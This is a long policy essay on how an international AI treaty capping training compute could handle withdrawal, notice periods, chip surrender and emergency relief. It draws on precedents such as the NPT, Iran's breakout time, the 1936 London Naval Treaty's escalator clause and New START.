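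In the model, Finke's four months is an upper limit on notice, set by C, the time an outsider needs to catch up. The MIRI draft's twelve months is a lower limit, set by the time the other parties need to protect themselves and check the departing state. If a breakout takes four months and the others need nine to react, Finke's clause would give them only four to eight months' warning. If an outsider could catch up in four months, the MIRI clause would keep a party bound for eight months too long.

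The two proposals disagree less than they appear to, because they make different assumptions about outsiders. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined but that a non-party could still build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in other potential AI developers or suppress their projects. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If those estimates are right, twelve months' notice would be safe once both countries had joined but dangerous for the United States if China stayed outside.

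### Comparing AI with Iran's nuclear programme

Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for setting limits by breakout time. For Iran, the term usually means the time needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the 2015 deal, which aimed to extend it to at least a year. Breakout time fell after the deal's limits broke down, and in July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, put it at one or two weeks. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026 have made the current figure much harder to estimate.

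The NPT's three-month notice period, copied from the Limited Test Ban Treaty, predates these calculations by decades. When Iran's breakout time was two months, it could in theory have given notice and been close to having enough material for a bomb by the time it left, because the NPT sets no numerical limit on enrichment under inspection. In the model, P could have been nearly as large as B, so the other parties would have had little more than three months' warning before Iran had the material, though longer before it had a bomb.

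The 2015 deal's one-year standard for breakout time was four times as long as the NPT's notice period, and it protected the other governments even if Iran gave no notice. They would still have needed inspectors to detect a breakout. But if inspectors discovered one after a month, the governments would have had about eleven months left to respond, rather than the one month they would have had if a breakout took only two. A longer breakout time is therefore worth more than an equally long notice period against a state that might cheat.

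However, a longer warning helps only if someone is willing to act on it. North Korea tested its first bomb 45 months after announcing its second exit from the NPT, and other governments did not prevent it.

*AI breakout time* proposes applying the Iranian approach to AI, but with a breakout time of at least two to three years. Breakout time here means the time needed to build an AI system that can fully automate AI research or help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons. The essay sets a longer target than Iran's for a good reason, which is that AI breakout times are harder to predict. Enriching the second half of the uranium for a bomb takes about as much work as the first half, but AI progress may accelerate as AI systems take over more research. An estimate of three years might turn out to be one year, and an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months. The essay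 calls for an actual breakout time of at least one year because governments are slow, though it describes this figure as somewhat arbitrary.

Meeting this target would mean undoing some existing progress. The essay estimates that AI is already one to two years from fully automating its own development, so it suggests destroying the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) of GPT-6 and other leading models. But anyone could continue from the best models with public weights, which the essay puts only six to eight months behind. At the current pace, destroying the leading models would therefore increase breakout time to between one and a half and just over two and a half years. To be confident of reaching two or three years, governments would probably also have to restrict chips. The essay suggests that the two measures could partly replace each other, so a treaty that permitted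 stronger models would allow each developer fewer chips.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had an easier starting point because Iran had no bombs, whereas the United States and China already have large numbers of AI chips and trained models. A treaty could hardly give these two countries a breakout time of several years without making them surrender or disable some of those chips or models.

### Breakout time can shrink during a treaty

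A notice period that is right at first might not stay right, because computing power could keep growing. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power doubles every six months, and the time a follower would need to secretly catch up with a paused leader falls from twelve months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A monitoring system that took ten months to detect a secret project would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

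Growing chip stocks would affect both limits on a notice period. If breakout time fell below the reaction time, the remaining parties would need longer notice. But if outsiders were also gaining computing power, the parties would want shorter notice so that they could respond. A fixed number of months in the withdrawal clause couldn't meet both needs. The treaty body could recalculate breakout times at each review, but the parties would do better to limit chip production from the start, because that would keep both problems from growing.

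Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives a more extreme estimate for Plan A. Under the plan, software progress would pause around 2030, but the world's computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure applies the same multiplier four times, which is a large extrapolation, and experiments that must run in sequence might not speed up as much. But even a two-week breakout would leave far too little time for a conference or a Security Council resolution.

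Plan A is meant to prevent this by making computing power easy to destroy. If the deal broke down, each side could use kill switches to destroy the chips the other had added since the deal began, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Forethought describes a version in which American data centres would be in Mongolia and need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, while China's would be in Canada and need messages from the United States. A state that defied the treaty would lose most of its chips and have to rebuild, so its breakout would take much longer.

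Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, for example, China would expect to lose its own data centres in return, and American developers might already have copied their new model to safety. The breakout could succeed in the few days a government might spend deciding whether to act. Kill switches would lengthen breakout time in practice only if each government believed that the other would use them almost immediately.

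## What must a departing state do before and after it leaves?

Notice gives the other parties time, but it doesn't reduce what the departing state can build. Drafters can limit this by requiring the state to give up equipment before it leaves, or by keeping some of its duties in force afterwards. Article XV of the MIRI draft relies mainly on giving up equipment.

### What Article XV requires

A state that withdraws by invoking its supreme interests must give twelve months' notice. During that time, it must cooperate while the treaty's technical body and the members of the Executive Council certify that, whatever its stated intentions, it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. "Dangerous AI" includes superintelligence and any system above the treaty's thresholds.

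A departing state's most concrete duty is to remove from its territory every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, along with equipment such as machines for making advanced chips. It can transfer the hardware to a custodian that the Executive Council approves or make it permanently inoperable. The technical body and Council members supervise the process.

After it leaves, the state can still face what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. A party may take them against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that that state is trying to build superintelligence. The party must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the treaty's members certify that the work has ended. Under Article XV, cooperating during the notice period helps a departing state avoid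 such actions.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, contains an earlier version of the article. It describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law". The earlier version required the departing state to cooperate only with the treaty body. The later draft also requires it to cooperate with the members of the Executive Council. This matters if the United States or China leaves, because either country can veto the technical body's decisions and could therefore obstruct the certification. The addition gives the other country its own right to take part.

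Some gaps remain. The Council decides by unanimity, so a departing United States could not send its chips abroad unless China approved the custodian. If they disagreed, the only lawful course would be to disable the chips. Article XV doesn't mention model weights or researchers. A government could copy the weights onto a few drives before the inspectors arrived. The technical body may arrange interviews with people who used to do restricted research, track where they work and place auditors in selected organisations, but only while the state is a party.

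Article XV imposes no legal duties that continue after a state withdraws, so the state doesn't have to admit inspectors or refrain from buying new chips. The draft relies instead on the threat of protective actions to stop a former party from rebuilding. Drafters could lawfully impose continuing duties, because the Vienna Convention releases a departing state from its obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise.

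### What other drafts require

Other proposals ask much less of a departing state.

| Draft | Grounds and notice | Special duties during notice | After exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | Supreme interests; 12 months | Help with certification; remove or disable chips and chipmaking equipment | Exposure to protective actions |
| Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Supreme interests, with a statement of events; 6 months | None | None |
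| Finke, 2026 | Extraordinary events; 4 months | None specified | None specified |

Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure MIRI later used. Parties would have to report where they kept large concentrations of advanced chips, but not move them. The exit clause resembles the NPT's, except that its six-month notice period starts when the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. The departing state doesn't have to notify the other parties or the Security Council, although another article requires parties to report suspected dangerous AI projects to the Council.

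Under that draft, a departing state would still have all its chips and could start a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired. No organisation could certify anything at first, because the draft left the creation of an international agency to later negotiations. The treaty could take effect with only two ratifications.

Finke specifies the grounds for withdrawal and the notice period, but leaves aside what the other parties should do if they consider a withdrawal unjustified. Finke gives the departing state no further duties, which fits the clause's purpose of letting a party stay ahead of an outsider. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left for this reason would have to give up its chips while its rival kept building, so it could not stay ahead.

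### Precedents for duties that outlast membership

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties in Article XV go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal provisions. However, governments have proposed similar duties for the NPT, and some existing agreements contain milder ones.

The NPT has a gap that an AI treaty could easily share. The inspection agreements it requires generally last only while a state remains a party. A state could therefore import nuclear equipment as a member in good standing, leave the treaty, and use the equipment to make weapons without inspections.

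After North Korea left, the European Union proposed closing this gap. Bunn and Timerbaev quote its 2005 position, under which all nuclear facilities and materials that a state had developed for peaceful purposes would stay under inspection and be restricted to peaceful uses. The state would also have to stop using anything it had acquired from another country and freeze those items, so that it could later dismantle them or return them to the supplier. The proposal comes close to Article XV, but would have required a state to give up only imported equipment. Japan wanted suppliers to be able to demand the return or "neutralization" of what they had provided. Australia and New Zealand argued more generally that parties should not be able to evade their commitments by leaving. The 2005 review conference adopted none of these ideas.

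In 2009 the Security Council made nonbinding recommendations to nuclear exporters in Resolution 1887, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). The resolution encourages exporters to reserve a right to demand their nuclear material and equipment back if the buyer ends or breaks its inspection agreement. That right would extend to plutonium or enriched uranium made with the imported equipment, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit* explains. The resolution also urges exporters to require that inspections of these items continue after the agreement ends.

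Such conditions apply only to what a state has imported. North Korea received a research reactor and fuel from the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and Soviet institutions trained its engineers. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, North Korea then learned to mine and refine uranium and to build its own reactors and a plutonium plant. If it had returned the Soviet reactor in 2003, it would still have had everything it had built itself.

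Return conditions could work better for AI chips, because almost every country imports them. Even American companies have their most advanced chips made in Taiwan, on Dutch machines. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, so it would be unlikely to demand the chips back if the United States withdrew. The part of the resolution about plutonium would also be hard to adapt to AI. The equivalent would be a right to recover models trained on supplied chips, but a supplier could never be sure that the departing state had not kept a copy.

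A departing state remains liable for breaches it committed before leaving, as Resolution 1887 reaffirms. This liability lets the other parties claim compensation but gives them no control over the state's equipment. Compensation would help them little if the breach had given the state a decisive lead in AI.

The Energy Charter Treaty imposes a stronger continuing duty, protecting existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. Investors can enforce such promises under investment treaties by bringing their own claims against a government, sometimes for billions of dollars. States still leave these treaties. Huikuri and Shim (2024) report in *Never Let Me Go* that governments unilaterally ended 176 bilateral investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, 75 of them India's.

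An AI treaty could borrow the idea by requiring a departing state to keep the chips it owned at exit open to inspection for, say, five years, which would cover most of their useful life. No investor would sue if the state expelled the inspectors, but the parties could create a financial penalty by having each member deposit money abroad, which it would forfeit by expelling them. Chips acquired after the exit would be exempt, so the duty would restrain the United States far less than a country that had trouble buying new ones.

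The Ottawa and nuclear prohibition treaties impose a different kind of continuing duty by keeping a departing state bound while it is involved in an armed conflict, even if the conflict does not involve mines, nuclear weapons or another party to the treaty. In an AI treaty, a rule this broad could bind the United States for years because of fighting unrelated to AI. Its strikes on Iran in 2026 might have been enough to trigger the rule.

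Drafters could limit the rule to wars between parties, when the temptation to use AI for military advantage would be greatest. But if the United States and China were at war, neither would be likely to let the other's inspectors stay. Each would then have to trust the other to keep its promise, unless the chips were already somewhere that neither could use them. The rule in the nuclear prohibition treaty is untested because, as Finke notes, no state has tried to leave that treaty.

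### Would a state hand over its chips?

An objection to Article XV is that a government leaving the treaty to build forbidden AI would refuse to surrender its chips, because it would need them and they could be worth tens of billions of dollars.

Past cases support the objection. North Korea did not offer to admit inspectors during its notice period in 1993. Six years after its second exit, the UN Security Council was still demanding that it retract its withdrawal and accept inspections again (*Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). Iraq had to let a UN commission oversee the destruction of its weapons of mass destruction, but only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with the inspections.

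Defenders of the duty can reply that it is useful even if the state refuses to carry it out, because other states can see the breach before the state leaves. Without the duty, a government could comply with every rule until the last day of its notice and begin training the next morning. A large data centre still running when the state should have emptied it would be an early warning to the others. The state could hardly hide this, since satellites can detect a big site's heat and power lines.

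That reply works only if the treaty sets a timetable, and Article XV doesn't. The departing state must cooperate throughout the twelve months, but it could promise to remove its chips in the last month. Drafters would need to add deadlines, such as 30 days for a full inventory and 60 days for closing the largest sites.

Surrendering chips in equal monthly steps would be too slow. Suppose a state with a million H100s gave up a twelfth of the original total each month. After eleven months it would still have about 83,000. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, as in the earlier estimates of training time, these could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. The state would have to give up more than 99 per cent of its chips before such a run took a year. A state that has surrendered most of its chips may therefore still be dangerous, so the biggest clusters should go first.

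The treaty also needs a consequence for a visible breach. The MIRI draft allows protective actions when a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of certain articles, but Article XV is not one of them. A state that keeps its chips in a monitored facility and runs existing models on them violates none of the listed articles. If it refused to move the chips, it could say that its hospitals and companies needed them. The other parties might suspect a planned breakout, but they would need credible evidence that one was imminent.

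A departing government's refusal to give up its data centres is weak evidence that it plans to race, because a government leaving over an economic slump would be nearly as reluctant to lose them. Refusal of a lighter demand would be more alarming. If the other parties asked only that inspectors stay while existing models kept running, a government with no plans for forbidden training would have less reason to object.

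The United States and China would have a further reason to refuse, because Article XV disarms only the state that leaves. If the treaty still had just two parties, an American withdrawal would end it for China as well, just when the United States had given up its large clusters and China still had its own. An American government is unlikely to accept that, and a Chinese government would see the same danger if China were the one to leave. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring the remaining power to take its chips out of use at the same pace as the departing one, until both had agreed on what would follow.

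### What the parties can arrange beforehand

Surrendering chips during the notice period depends on a government cooperating when it has the least reason to. Other measures could be in place from the day the treaty takes effect.

| Measure | What the departing state must do | What the others must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing chips during notice | Ship or disable them | Supervise | The state can refuse |
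| Inspections after exit | Admit inspectors | Send them | The state can expel them |
| Return of supplied chips | Ship them back | Demand them | The state can refuse, and it keeps chips it made itself |
| Expiring chip licences | Nothing | Stop renewing them | Older chips may not need a licence |
| Kill switches | Nothing | Decide to use them | They may hesitate |
| Data centres in third countries | Nothing | Have the host shut or seize them | The host may yield to pressure |
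| Forfeited deposit | Nothing | Keep the money | A lead in AI may be worth more |

Scher and colleagues suggest three measures for parties that want stronger barriers to withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. Manufacturers could build locks into all new AI chips so that the chips keep working only with regular approval from several parties. Or the parties could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. The draft includes none of these measures and keeps to what they call minimal deterrence.

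Licences have an advantage over kill switches because the chips stop if the other parties do nothing. With a kill switch, a government must decide during a crisis to destroy billions of dollars' worth of a rival's property, and Forethought doubted that either side would do it in time. But a licence that expires by default could also shut down useful services because of a missed deadline, and a party could threaten to withhold its approval in an unrelated quarrel, such as a trade dispute. The locks would apply only to new chips, so a departing state could keep using its older ones for several years. The locks would also have to resist tampering by a government that had the chips in its own buildings.

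Placing data centres abroad avoids that last problem, since the owner would first have to get the chips back, but it moves much of the risk to the host. A small country might not dare to cut off a superpower, and a host close to one of the powers could lose the chips to an invasion. The host might also leave the treaty while other countries' chips were still on its territory. A treaty that used hosts would need separate exit terms for them, such as a duty to let owners or inspectors remove the chips before the host's withdrawal took effect.

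None of these arrangements would control what researchers know, but the remaining parties could offer them work elsewhere. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful employment. A 1992 US law also offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet and Baltic scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology. If only a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, a visa programme of that size could weaken a departing state's project. It would not need that state's cooperation, although a determined government could stop its researchers from travelling.

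### Is this still a right to leave?

Under the MIRI draft, a former party could end up with less AI infrastructure than it had as a member. Members can keep large clusters in monitored facilities and use them for permitted purposes, such as running existing models. A state that completed the withdrawal procedure would have no cluster larger than 16 H100s. Inspections and the treaty's limits on research would no longer apply to it, but working towards superintelligence could bring a military strike. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that the other parties would consider a departing state to have forgone its right to AI infrastructure, and that it would have to negotiate any other arrangement separately.

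This is still legally a withdrawal, since the state stops being a party and states may agree in advance on the consequences of leaving. Under Article XV, a government has the right to leave, but it loses the power to do what it probably wanted to leave for. That fits the draft's premise that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If that is true, it would make little sense to let a state build it after a year's notice. But the government most likely to leave is one that no longer believes the premise, and it would regard these terms as a punishment.

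A former party might also dispute the legality of protective actions. The draft bases them on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and the Charter prevails over other treaties where they conflict. The draft's parties promise not to retaliate against properly limited protective actions, but a former party would no longer be bound by that promise, so a strike on its data centres could start a war.

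Harsh terms also make giving notice less attractive than defying the treaty. A state that gives notice must begin to surrender its chips, while one that starts a forbidden training run without notice keeps them until someone stops it. The Executive Council can order a violator to give up hardware, which would reduce this difference for most countries, but the United States and China could each block such an order. Either could therefore avoid the draft's heaviest duty by defying the treaty instead of withdrawing openly, which would deprive the other parties of the warning that notice is meant to give them.

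A departing state has more reason to reconsider if its chips have been stored rather than destroyed. A government that had sent its chips to a custodian could revoke its notice in the tenth month and get them back, which would be impossible if it had destroyed them. Drafters who hope that some states will change their minds should therefore prefer storage, as long as the custodian is secure.

The treaty could also let a departing state choose between surrendering its chips and keeping them under inspection for several years. Under the second option, the state would keep its existing AI services and be free of the treaty's other rules, so withdrawal could benefit a government that didn't want to build forbidden systems. It wouldn't help a government that was leaving because someone outside the treaty was about to overtake it, since that government would need its chips for the training that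 the inspectors were there to prevent.

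## Could a state get relief without leaving?

A government that is worried about a state outside an AI treaty may object only to the treaty's compute cap. Leaving would free it from the cap but would also end the inspections that show it what the other parties are building. Drafters can instead let a state loosen some of its duties while staying in the treaty.

A treaty can offer states several forms of relief without withdrawal. An escape clause lets a state set aside some duties for a limited time in an emergency. A suspension right can let a state suspend the whole treaty, usually in wartime. A matching right lets parties exceed a limit once someone else has exceeded it. A fast amendment procedure lets the parties change a technical limit without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty, but unlike the other devices, it needs the agreement of other states.

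### Relief in an emergency

Escape clauses involve much the same bargain as exit clauses, but Helfer warns in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that they may excuse a state from complying just when compliance matters most. Drafters therefore usually require a state that uses one to give something up or accept a review.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade let a member raise trade barriers if unforeseen imports seriously injured its producers, and members did so 150 times between 1950 and 1994. A member that did this was supposed to compensate its trading partners or face equivalent retaliation, but both became rare. Members instead came to rely on challenging doubtful claims of injury before the World Trade Organization, as they did when the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002.

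Human rights treaties let governments restrict some rights in a national emergency. Helfer describes two studies of this power. One found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to invoke it, and that they generally said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments with weaker courts gave less information and kept their emergencies going for years. The other found that autocracies, but not democracies, violated more rights during declared emergencies. Domestic courts and voters seem to have restrained governments more than the treaties' procedures did, so an escape clause in an AI treaty might restrain the United States more than China.

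A tariff is also easier to reverse than a training run. If a government trained a forbidden model during a pandemic, the model would still exist when the pandemic ended. Drafters could limit an escape clause to duties that a state can suspend temporarily without lasting harm. The clause might, for example, allow a government to use extra chips to run existing models for medical research, but not to train a model above the cap.

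### The escalator clause of 1936

The best example of a matching right is in the London Naval Treaty of 1936, which Britain, France and the United States signed after Japan ended the Washington limits. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons and was to last until the end of 1942. Japan was free to exceed the treaty's limits, so the drafters made several of them adjustable.

One adjustment was automatic. The treaty limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose.

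Article 25, usually called the escalator clause, covered the size of battleships, aircraft carriers and submarines. A state outside the treaty triggered it by authorising, building or acquiring a ship that exceeded the limits. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a party that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly how far it meant to exceed the limits, and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notice, every party could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

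Even then, a party had to send the others a ship's details before laying the keel, though it no longer had to wait four months between announcing the ship and starting work on it.

### How the parties used it in 1938

In February 1938 Japan refused to reveal its shipbuilding plans. Britain and the United States had heard that it was building oversized battleships, but they could not prove it. On 8 March US Secretary of State Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship.

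Norman Davis, who led the American delegation at the naval conference, thought this ruled out Article 25. He preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, according to *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*. But Article 26 only let a party change its building programme for the current year, whereas Article 25 could lift the limits on size for the rest of the treaty. The US Navy wanted to use Article 25 and act alone, so that no agreement with Britain would restrict its plans, while Davis wanted the two countries to act together.

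The government and Britain both used Article 25, acting together and giving notice at the end of March. In its note, as reported in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain argued that it had to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them.

The United States at first wanted no new limit. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that at a meeting on 12 April, Admiral Lord Chatfield argued for Britain that even a high limit would be better than none. France feared that without a limit, other European navies would start building larger ships. In May Washington agreed to a limit of 45,000 tons but refused to go lower. The Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* shows that the United States offered Britain that figure or no agreed limit.

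On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons, an increase of 29 per cent. The limit on guns stayed at 16 inches. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told the House of Commons that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would build nothing above 40,000 tons for now (Hansard (1938)).

Consultation therefore preserved a limit, but on the terms of the United States, which wanted the largest ships. It also minded least if the talks failed and left no limit at all. An AI treaty could avoid this by stating in advance how far the cap would rise if the parties could not agree.

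The change also spread beyond the states that Japan threatened. Britain had a separate naval treaty with Germany, and on the same day the two signed a similar protocol that allowed Germany to build larger battleships too.

It is less clear that the clause caused an arms race. Japanese naval officials warned that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others actually exceeded 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past. But Japan had already begun the battleship Yamato in November 1937, about five months before the British and American notices. 19FortyFive's *The Yamato-Class Has a Message for Today's Navy (And It Isn't Pretty)* gives the calibre of the Yamato's guns as 18.1 inches, so the parties could not match them even under the new limits. There was no time for a second round under the clause, because Britain renounced the treaty in September 1939, soon after the Second World War began.

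### Changing a limit quickly

The 1938 protocol also amended the treaty quickly. The parties signed it 79 days after their April meeting, and it took effect the same day, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). They could move quickly because there were few of them and the limits would otherwise have lapsed.

A treaty with many parties needs a different procedure. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten existing limits by a qualified majority if they cannot reach consensus. The change binds every party six months after formal notice, without new ratifications. An AI treaty could use a similar rule to lower the compute cap as algorithms improve, which a matching right could not do. But the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, so a government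 worried about a state outside the treaty could not count on an amendment to raise the cap.

### Suspending without a right to

If a treaty offers no relief, a state may stop performing some of its duties and call this a suspension. The Vienna Convention allows suspension if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree. A state that suspends on its own usually has to invoke another party's serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances, which are also grounds under the Convention.

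Russia relied on both when it suspended New START in February 2023. The two countries had agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, complaining that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors away. It later postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission and refused to reschedule it. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach on both counts, as *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) recounts.

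Russia replied that the United States was the one in serious breach. According to Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box*, Russia said the United States exceeded the treaty's limits because it had not properly converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use. Russia also argued that Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, and that this contradicted the treaty's underlying principles and amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances.

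The United States disputed each alleged breach, said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors, and called the suspension legally invalid. Its answer to the second argument seems strong, because Russia promised to keep observing the limits on its weapons, so the change in relations had evidently not transformed Russia's central duties under the treaty. The claim about launchers and bombers was a better legal ground, if true. But the treaty's commission was the place to settle it, and Russia had refused to meet there.

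The United States then withheld data, notifications, test-flight measurements and inspections of its own sites. It described these steps as countermeasures, which are breaches that international law permits in response to another state's breach if they are proportionate and reversible. By the time the treaty expired in February 2026, neither side had inspected the other for almost six years. Russia had last declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States later reported that it could not verify whether Russia still complied. Under the escalator clause, the parties had loosened the limits and kept exchanging information, whereas Russia promised to keep the limits but stopped exchanging information. Russia's approach would be worse for an AI treaty, because a promise to respect a compute cap means little without inspections.

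Russia suspended the Conventional Forces in Europe treaty in 2007, complaining that NATO members had not ratified an updated version, which they were refusing to do until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova. One argument for allowing suspension is that a state with a right to leave must also have the lesser right to pause. The argument against it is that a state that leaves gives up the treaty's benefits, while one that suspends can try to keep the others bound. The United States never recognised Russia's suspension, but Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) notes that this made no material difference to what Russia did. Russia did not formally leave until 2023, so its supposedly temporary suspension lasted about sixteen years.

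Ukraine had a more sympathetic case. The Ottawa Convention barred it from leaving during the war with Russia, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Its best legal argument is that Russia's full-scale invasion fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Ukraine had given up landmines. But the parties had promised never to use mines "under any circumstances" and had expressly barred wartime exits, so they plainly foresaw war. If Ukraine could avoid the wartime rule by calling its exit a suspension, the rule would have little effect.

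Like the Washington treaty, the 1936 naval treaty let a party at war suspend its duties, and that party had to tell the others which ones. The others would then consult and could suspend duties of their own. After the war, all the parties would meet to set a date for the limits to resume. An AI treaty could include such a right but bar parties from suspending inspections, much as human rights treaties list some rights that parties can't suspend even in an emergency.

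### A matching right for AI

The table adapts the escalator clause to a compute cap. The figures in the last column are illustrative.

| Element | Article 25 of the 1936 treaty | Possible AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A non-party authorises, builds or acquires an oversized ship | A technical panel verifies a party's breach or a non-party's training run above the cap |
| Notice | To all parties, with reasons and the planned departure | The same, with the panel's findings |
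| Consultation | Three months | 30 days |
| If talks fail | Each party decides how far to exceed the limits | The cap doubles for all complying parties |
| Monitoring | Parties still share details of each ship | Inspections continue, and parties declare each large run in advance |
| Duration | The rest of the treaty | One year, renewable if the panel finds that the threat remains |

The main advantage of a matching right is that a party could get relief quickly while inspectors stay in place. A party facing a rapidly advancing state outside the treaty wants a short notice period for withdrawal, while the remaining parties want a long one. A matching right could give the first party some relief after 30 days, so the treaty could keep a long notice period. The other parties would also know the size of any new training run, which they would not if that party had left.

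Proof would be a problem, as it was in 1938. A non-party may be secretive about its data centres for reasons unrelated to large training runs. The British inference from Japan's silence turned out to be right, but a government that wanted a higher cap anyway could use the same reasoning as a pretext. The panel could accept weaker evidence for one temporary doubling than for a larger increase. If a party breaches the treaty, the clause should also deny the higher cap to that party, so that it doesn't benefit from cheating.

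The larger danger is that each step leads to another. An outsider might answer the parties' higher cap with a bigger run of its own, which would entitle them to double the cap again. Seven doublings would raise a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to more than 10²⁶. That would take about seven months if the parties could double the cap every 30 days, or about seven years if they could do so once a year. But a slow clause would do little for a party facing an outsider that had jumped far ahead. If the outsider's first run used 10²⁶ FLOP, a single doubling would leave the parties with one-fiftieth of that, and they would probably still want to leave.

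Matching also helps only if having the same capability makes a state safer. A navy could use a large battleship against another. But if the forbidden AI system might escape human control, a second one would add to the danger. A government that accepted this would rather stop the outsider, as the MIRI draft proposes, than copy it.

A matching right therefore suits a cap set well below the level the parties consider dangerous. MIRI's proposed cap leaves some room, since three doublings would bring it to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still less than developers had used by 2025. The parties would have to permit fewer doublings as better algorithms shrank that margin.
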